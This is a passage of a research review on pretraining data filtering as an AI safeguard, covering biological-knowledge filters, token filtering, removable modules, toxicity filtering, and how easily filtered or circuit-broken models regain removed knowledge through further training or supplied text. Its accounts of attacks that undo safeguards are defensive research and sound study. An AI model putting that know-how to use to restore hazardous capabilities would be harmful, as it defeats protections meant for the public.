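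*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public experiment of this sort, and O'Brien and colleagues built their biological weapons filter for it. Their main test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. One asks which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, a fact that someone working on gene therapy would also need.

### A word list and a cautious classifier

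The WMDP team had already labelled 24,453 scientific papers as containing proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave about 15,000 of them to Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across the labelled proxy and general biology papers were in the proxy papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are narrow, such as "filoviruses", but others, such as "bioinformatics", appear in many kinds of harmless research.

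The full version of the filter sends documents with at least two of the terms to a classifier, which processes long texts in chunks. It rejects the whole document if the classifier assigns any chunk a probability above 0.0105, or slightly more than 1%, of containing proxy knowledge. Because most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, the team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms.

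The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Half of the mid-training text came from the web, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and instructions with answers. The strong filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and slightly more in mid-training. The weak filter was identical in pretraining, but in mid-training it added the classifier, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

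On a labelled test set, the word list had 98% recall and 44% precision. That set contained a far higher share of proxy papers than the web does, so precision on ordinary text is probably lower. The team also had Llama label about 75,000 web documents flagged by the word list, and it classified only about 11% as containing proxy knowledge. If that sample is typical, roughly nine in ten web pages removed by the word list were harmless.

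The classifier also rejected some documents by mistake, including an article on oil prices, a programmer's question about disguising source code, and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19.

### What the filtered models knew

The table shows accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests and on the general knowledge test MMLU.

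| Filter | Biology proxy, multiple choice | Biology proxy, free completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 57.37 |

The weak filter halved the model's lead over guessing on multiple choice, from 18 points to 9, and cut it by 84% on free completion. The strong filter reduced free-completion performance to chance but lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Differences of a point or two between the filters could easily be random variation.

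Nearly all of the weak filter's gain in general average comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.08 to 54.05. Some extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by even more. The test therefore seems sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with biology, so the higher average doesn't show that filtering improved the model.

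The more informative result is that filtering did little harm to unrelated knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues write in their summary that they were surprised to remove so much text with so little effect, and that they now think developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. They also tried adding deliberately false biology papers to the mid-training data, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

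### Why the two biology scores differ

The four options in a multiple-choice question contain clues to the answer. Someone who always picked the longest option would score 46% on WMDP-Bio. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the options without the questions, the models still scored between 50% and 55%. There were 405 questions that all three models got right this way. The strongly filtered model scored 49% on those questions but only 35% on the other 868, so the multiple-choice column in the table leaves out the 405.

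In free completion, the model sees the question without the options. The researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers, one at a time:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i} \ln p(a_i \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token of the answer and |*a*| is the answer's length. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring badly just for having more tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Because the options never appear together in the prompt, the model can't rule out the ones that look out of place.

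Some of the filtered models' remaining lead on multiple choice is therefore probably guesswork. But people can often recognise an answer they couldn't have produced, and the same may be true of models, so free completion could miss some knowledge. Free completion also leaves little room for measurement, since even the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance. A score of 25% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no knowledge of the subject.

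The filtered models might also have done worse because the filter removed quiz questions along with the biology, giving the models less practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the proxy questions, so the gap between them barely changed.

### A third less knowledge

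Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a relative reduction of 33%. The calculation counts only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

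$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Suppose a model answers correctly when it has learned the answer and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. The unfiltered model would then have learned about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%, so filtering cut an already small amount of knowledge by about a third. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and moving the two scores to opposite ends of their margins gives a reduction of between 25% and 41%.

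By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 50% reduction on multiple choice. The two results don't show which filter is better, because the projects used different models, target subjects and questions. If Anthropic's test included questions that a model can answer from the options alone, the true loss of knowledge could be larger than 33%, because filtering doesn't remove the ability to answer those questions.

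At the threshold that produced the 33%, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance in mathematics, code, prose, general knowledge or natural science. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Their search for the best classifier is a warning. They compared six methods, from a list of hazardous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules about what counts as harmful. They had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they generated some. One version of Claude wrote the harmless examples by answering ordinary science questions, and another, which doesn't refuse requests, wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples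 scored 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team combined it with the small classifier in a two-step filter. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier alone worked well and produced the 33% reduction.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages were too different from the synthetic test documents, and that the written rules missed distinctions that the small model had learned from examples. Either way, a high score on labelled documents doesn't guarantee that a filter will work, so the developer has to train a model on the filtered text and test it for dangerous knowledge.

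### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

Labelling single tokens is difficult because their meaning depends on context. The word "virus", for example, may belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and selected about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity. Finally, they trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across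 the corpus with less computation.

They tried two ways of removing the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the text intact but doesn't train the model to predict those tokens:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The multiplier *m<sub>t</sub>* is 0 if token *x<sub>t</sub>* is medical and 1 otherwise. In the sentence "She took some ibuprofen and went back to the garden", training would skip the prediction of "ibuprofen". But the model would still read the word when predicting what comes next, and could learn something about it from the words around it. The other method, replacement, prevents this by both skipping the prediction and swapping the word for a placeholder. The drawback is that the model then trains on sentences with missing words.

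Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with different amounts of filtering, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened predictions of medical text equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less.

They describe the size of the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

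The slowdown is the computing power used to train the filtered model divided by the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token replacement. The model trained with token replacement therefore predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

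The 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't measure how much more computing power someone would need to teach the model medicine afterwards. The exact figure is also uncertain. Computing power in a series of models like this normally grows with the square of model size, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/870 as much as the largest. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to rely on extending the curve beyond the models that the researchers trained.

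The effect was also large on other tests. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On everyday health questions, another language model judged the token-filtered model's answers to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Evidence also suggests that single tokens matter for biological proxy knowledge. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes fine-tuning a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on papers containing the missing knowledge, then estimating how much each token had helped. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the loss on the proxy questions about 21 times as much as filtering random tokens.

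Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the threshold to catch nearly all medical tokens, but this removes more harmless text and weakens the model's other knowledge. Removing that text harms larger models less because they can learn more from what remains.

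### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Dangerous subjects overlap with others, so a developer has to decide how much related text to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of them. Their weak filter deleted only biology articles. Their strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain a lot of biology but also much that a developer would want to keep.

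Even a few documents that a filter misses can also matter. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish ones. When even a few got through, the model quickly got better at predicting Spanish.

A proposed method tolerates labelling mistakes better by reserving a small part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as biology can change only those weights, and the developer sets them to zero after training. Biology that the labels missed also tends to end up there, because the model is already using those weights for biology. On Wikipedia, this method removed more biology than either filter for the same loss of other knowledge.

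Protein models offer a cleaner test of a filter's precision, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations. Unfiltered models got steadily better at these predictions as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins but 99% as much on other proteins, so the filter was quite precise.

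However, the effect differed greatly between viruses. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the filter made almost no difference to predictions of mutations. A developer who looked only at the average could think the filter had removed knowledge that the model still had.

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models, as did Rathi and Radford. Both studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the unfiltered one improves faster as size increases. The gap can therefore widen even while the filtered model slowly learns more, which is compatible with the earlier finding that larger models can learn rarer facts and so need fewer missed documents to learn from. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs, which might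 learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses. *DETER* (2026) suggests that token filtering may become more important at that scale.

### Can a filter spare useful biology in a leading model?

Anthropic has since decided not to rely on data filtering to prevent misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It found that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect. A filter broad enough to work would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic also expects filtering to help less as models do more of their own research with tools. It prefers classifiers that check requests and answers.

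This is compatible with the 33% reduction in its earlier experiment, because a filter can remove a third of a mid-sized model's dangerous knowledge without visible drawbacks and still leave a much stronger model able to help someone build a weapon. By 2025, Anthropic and others had already filtered some hazardous text from the training data of leading models, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of these developers explained what they removed or how they measured the effect.

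Filtered models can still use facts in the prompt, which directly supports the argument about tools. O'Brien and colleagues based 1,000 questions on the abstracts of proxy papers. Their filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

The argument about precision is harder to assess because Anthropic hasn't published the measurements behind it. The result could depend on how good the filter was and on what replaced the text it removed. *Deep Ignorance* filled the gap in the weak filter's mid-training data with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, which may explain why the models lost so little general biology knowledge. If Anthropic replaced the missing biology with ordinary web pages, its models would have lost more.

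The proxy questions can't settle the dispute either. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can recall facts, while a person trying to make a weapon would need help with planning, equipment and failed experiments. The tests of harmless knowledge have a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check whether useful biology had survived, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. The remaining questions are a reasonable way to measure the filter's side effects on general biology, but they don't test knowledge that vaccine researchers need. The filter removed papers including a study of hepatitis B patients and a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease.

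The published evidence is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that changing pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more cautious, noting that filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but reportedly failed in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and that developers disclose too little for anyone to explain the difference. It also finds that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for niche topics within them.

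The *International AI Safety Report 2026* favours filtering for broad domains but adds that whether a text is harmful often depends on context, which supports Anthropic's side of the argument. A developer can probably keep a model from learning virology, but it is much less clear that filtering can remove only the virology that helps with weapons.

A capable model might also work out the missing facts from the harmless ones it has learned. This must be possible in principle, since scientists discovered those facts, but nobody has measured how often a filtered model can do it. The language models in the experiments described here had at most about 7 billion parameters. A better test would filter the training data of a much larger model, replace the lost text with harmless biology, and have experts compare how much the model helps with dangerous and benign projects that are realistic for a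 laboratory.

Precision would matter less if a developer offered two models. Most users could have the filtered one, while vetted biologists used a copy that the developer had trained further on the removed text. According to Rathi and Radford, the developer wouldn't have to train the second model from scratch. Ordinary users would still lose some useful biology, but most would seldom need research-level virology.

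## How durable is a model's ignorance?

A filter can stop a model from learning a subject during pretraining, but not from learning it later. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on any text, including the text the developer left out. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore what a safeguard removed.

Researchers measure it by attacking their own models. They train a filtered model on the missing subject, test it at intervals, and record when it catches up with an unfiltered model of the same size:

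$$N^{*} = \min\{N : S(\theta_N) \ge S_{\text{unfiltered}}\}$$

Here *θ<sub>N</sub>* is the filtered model after *N* tokens of further training, and *S* is its score on a chosen test. If the test measures loss, the model catches up when its loss falls to the unfiltered model's level. The result depends on the test, the attacker's text, and the attacker's skill in choosing training settings. Tokens are a poor unit for comparing models of different sizes, because larger models need more computation per token. As a rule of thumb, training a model with *P* parameters on *N* tokens takes about 6*PN* arithmetic operations.

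### Three results that seem to conflict

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on the WMDP team's papers, which contain biological proxy knowledge. After 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered baseline on the proxy questions. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

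*DETER* reports almost the opposite. A 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained without the most medical fifth of its corpus, matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. Maiwald and colleagues found that their largest filtered protein model matched the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins after $47 to $79 of computing.

The table also includes an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, who retrained a model whose original training data excluded Wikipedia's biology articles. One exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The protein figure comes from the study, and the others are calculated with the 6*PN* rule.

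| Study | Parameters | Test | Further training | ExaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological proxy questions | More than 305 million tokens | More than 13 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 14 to 24 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 85 million tokens | 0.13 |
| *DETER* | 1 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0006 |

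The *Deep Ignorance* and protein results are more similar than they first appear. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* training runs would cost about $50, so "300 million tokens" and "under $80" represent similar effort. With that effort, the protein models had caught up but the language models had not. However, Maiwald and colleagues describe the *Deep Ignorance* models as taking up to 10,000 steps to recover, which would make the two results more similar still.

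*DETER*'s figure is about 20,000 times lower, probably mainly because the target its filtered model had to reach was an easy one. Before any further training, that model's loss on medical papers was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. Both models had learned from educational web pages, so neither had seen many research papers. Training the filtered model on a novel's length of text from medical papers could teach it how such papers are written, which would lower its loss without teaching it much medicine.

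The paper's own results support this explanation. When a filtered model with 521 million parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on papers, its loss on the answers to medical questions was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's. The gap had been 1.37 at the start, so the model had not recovered at all on the questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on questions, and by that measure *DETER*'s filtered models had not recovered either.

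Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, but their model needed about 700 times as many tokens to catch up as a *DETER* model of similar size. Their unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles and was tested on more of them, so the model catching up to it probably had a much larger gap to close. *DETER* also searched for the settings that restored each model fastest, and a less thorough search makes any safeguard look more durable.

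### Does ignorance last longer in larger models?

For protein models, the compute needed for recovery rose with size, from 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to 4.1–4.6 at 650 million and 14–24 at 3 billion. Part of the increase comes from larger models using more compute per token. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they learn faster. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind.

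Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as contrary to their own result, but the two studies may conflict less than that suggests. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If pretraining compute grows quickly enough with model size, the compute needed to recover can rise even as its share of pretraining compute falls.

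### Cheap computing, scarce text

In all the experiments, filtering lasted longer than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, but the size of the advantage varied. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens to restore the knowledge in an unlearned model and 85 million in a filtered one. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, but undoing the replacement of individual medical tokens took 13 times as many.

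Recovery takes little computing power under any of these safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much, because someone who can run 100 can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good text to be harder to get. The WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection with truly dangerous content would need expertise that is harder to find.

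For proteins, this barrier is much weaker, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. They found some support for controlling data, because removing some viral families had little effect on predictions for the others. But when they fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered 63% of what it had lost in predicting the effects of viral mutations, measured against the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning.

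Durability therefore depends partly on who else can get the missing text. A filter protects more when that text is scarce and only an expert could assemble it than when anyone can download it. These tests all use harmless stand-ins, so they can't show how much training it would take to make a model useful to someone planning an attack.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* proposes using some of the removed documents to make the model harder to retrain. During pretraining, the developer occasionally takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, the step is

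$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;\,\text{removed text})$$

The plus sign means this step raises the loss, whereas an ordinary training step has a minus sign and lowers it. The constant *c* sets the strength of the step. In the main experiments, one such step followed every 50 ordinary ones and used the most clearly medical quarter of the removed text. This added about 2% to the computing power used for pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

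| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression tripled the requirement for the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 for the largest. The largest model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Suppression harmed performance on biology more, but not much more than filtering alone did.

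At the prices in the protein study, 2.09 million tokens of further training would still cost only about four cents, up from a fifth of a cent. The advantage also depends on the test. After 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but no worse than the one with token filtering. Nobody has yet tried suppression and token filtering together.

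Testing only the finished model, without retraining it, can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. Training algorithms keep a running record of past updates, and *DETER* normally keeps separate records for ordinary steps and suppression steps. When the two shared a record in a 113-million-parameter model, suppression raised medical loss by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of retraining. Sharing the record also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology, where loss rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

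Suppression also makes the filter's false alarms more harmful. A harmless document that the classifier mistakes for a medical one may be both removed from the training data and included in the text the model trains against. The researchers chose documents for suppression at a threshold with 94% precision to limit these errors.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A developer can also let the model learn the subject, but only in weights that are easy to delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, which controls which parts of a network each piece of text can change. Shilov and colleagues' method of reserving weights for biology is a version of it:

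$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x)$$

The mask *m*(*x*) assigns a 0 or a 1 to every weight, and for text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights get a 1. After Shilov and colleagues deleted those weights, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up, the same as under their strict filter. The method required about 6% more computing power to reach the same performance on general knowledge.

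Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They worked at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

*E*<sub>core</sub> is the part of the layer that is always active, *E<sub>i</sub>* is the module for subject *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every batch of that text, but in the main experiment the rest of the model learned from only half of them. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

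The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. With four modules, one training run produces 16 combinations of subjects. A developer who relied on filtering would need to train a separate model for each.

Roland and colleagues score each model by comparing its loss with the unfiltered model's loss over the course of training. A score of 0.60 means that the model predicts a subject as well as the unfiltered one did 60% of the way through. On this measure, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When half of the training data had no labels, deletion worked much better, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. As with Shilov and colleagues' reserved weights, the modules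 seem to absorb much of the unlabelled text on their subjects.

Even after effective removal, a model scores well above zero on the removed topic, because much of what helps it predict specialist text is ordinary language. In a test on children's stories, a small model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines after researchers deleted the module for them, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen such stories.

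Roland and colleagues tested durability by retraining their 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The modular and filtered models regained little, while an unlearned model regained most of what it had lost. *DETER*'s filtered model needed only about a fifth as much text to recover. One likely reason is that Roland and colleagues included research papers on other subjects in the general text, so their filtered models had already been trained on how papers are written. They describe the test as simulating a limited attacker and expect even filtered models to recover partially with more text.

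Compared with unfiltered models, the protection from filtering grew with scale, up to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues note that larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. If a large filtered model still knows enough to be dangerous, it matters little that the unfiltered version knows more.

The developer of an open model would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, because anyone could otherwise switch them back on. A company that hosts its model could keep the modules for vetted users. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models and may never do so, according to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Nobody knows yet how well the separation survives post-training, and some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

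### Giving the model the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use an abstract given in the prompt, so someone who wants a filtered model's help may not need to retrain it. Reading is a general skill that the models learned from the rest of the corpus, so removing biology papers does little to weaken it.

But the test was easy, because the researchers wrote the questions so that a non-expert could answer them trivially with the abstract at hand. A filtered model might do worse at combining several papers or noticing that one of them is wrong, which would require more background knowledge. The route also depends on the user or a search tool finding the right text.

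Filtered models resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer if they had also undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it handles an unwanted subject. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers trained the model further and then supplied the abstract. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when they trained models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same training left the filtered models' ignorance intact. For an open model, circuit breaking is therefore a much less durable defence than filtering.

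### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A filter removes documents that state a dangerous fact, but the remaining documents may contain indirect evidence of it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could combine such evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from "City 50337" to known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. No statement named the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it. The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

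It did this without any of the statements in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, the model essentially failed, which suggests it had worked out the city during training. In other tasks, models inferred the bias of a coin from individual flips, or the definition of a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, but results were unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

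These results show that a model can still learn a fact after every explicit statement of it has been deleted from the training data. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. The model was fine-tuned on about 5,000 statements about each city and little else, whereas hints in a pretraining corpus would be rarer and mixed with trillions of unrelated tokens. The model also already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, while a model that has never learned a dangerous technique would have to work out the technique itself.

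*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about examples they see later. It also cites evidence that a model can describe a behaviour it learned only from examples.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and current models usually reason at length before they answer. Such a model might not need to infer the missing fact during training, because it could recall several harmless facts and combine them when someone asks. A test of immediate recall could therefore miss what the model can work out by reasoning.

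## Does removing toxic text make a model behave better?

A model that never learned virology can't help with it, however cleverly the request is worded. But any model that writes fluent English can produce an insult, because insults consist mostly of ordinary words, so the developer's concern is how likely the model is to do so. Removing rude text from the training data could make insults less likely, but it could also make the model worse at recognising them, which developers usually want it to do, for example to moderate a forum.

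Researchers use "toxic" to describe insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people. In practice, they count a text as toxic if a classifier gives it a high score. One widely used classifier, Perspective API, was trained on forum comments that people had rated, and it scores text from 0 to 1. It gives some neutral text high scores, and its scores reflect the raters' values.

### What a toxicity filter takes out

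In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed web documents that scored above a chosen toxicity threshold on Perspective API, then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Models identified toxicity best when the researchers instead removed the least toxic documents.

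Filtering also made the models worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Average performance fell by 2.0% when the filter removed 24% of the documents and by 2.7% when it removed 39%. Having less text could explain only some of this loss, because removing the most toxic 5% lowered performance by 0.7%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%. Books may be part of the explanation, since many contain swearing and sex but are also long and well edited. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from another corpus, the models' writing became less toxic, but they got worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions.

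Toxicity filters can also remove mentions of some groups of people more than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text that named people listed in a public database. A common list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective API removed about 0.1% of mentions in every group, so the imbalance depends on the filter.

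### Marking toxic text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep the toxic text and label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split their training documents into sentences, scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. An ordinary model learns to reproduce the whole mixture:

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

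Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of writing sentence *x*. If 5% of the corpus is toxic, a model that matches it perfectly writes toxic sentences 5% of the time. With markers, the model learns the two kinds of text separately, just as a model that recognises a text's source can make different predictions about the nurse depending on that source. The developer starts each answer with the "good" marker, so the model samples only from *p*(*x* | good).

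In models with 124 million parameters, the markers cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering reduced toxicity nearly as much, but unlike the markers, it lowered accuracy on a language test. A model trained with markers only in the second half of the run ended up more toxic than one trained with them throughout.

These scores may overstate how well the method works, because Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training text and to grade the results. When they used another language model to search for prompts that would elicit toxic answers, toxicity kept rising over ten rounds. The model has still learned to write toxic text, and anyone with the weights can prompt it to do so with the "bad" marker.

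Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid this by letting a model read toxic text without training it to predict that text. They mainly used loss masking, as in the earlier experiment on medical words. They applied it during the last 4 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model's training, after replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter.

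The experiment measured recognition with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to decide whether a comment is toxic. The probe did better on the masked model than on one trained in the ordinary way on the same posts, and the masked model wrote much less toxic text. Training only on the harmless sentences from those posts did not improve recognition. To recognise toxic text, a model therefore seems to need to read it but not to practise writing it.

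A second experiment separates knowledge from behaviour more directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors but masked the loss on the authors' names, so the models were not trained to produce them. Compared with ordinary training, masking reduced the share of answers that used a name from 34.3% to 4.1%, while the share of questions answered fully correctly fell only from 28.2% to 20.8%.

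### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of clean text the same.

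The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, up to 20%. The researchers then tried to make them less toxic by prompting them for respectful text or by steering. Steering finds the direction in which a model's activations differ between toxic and harmless text, then shifts them toward the harmless side as the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts: ToxiGen, which concerns minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains unfinished texts that invite toxic endings. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, a measure of how much each method damages the model.

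| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 4chan | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
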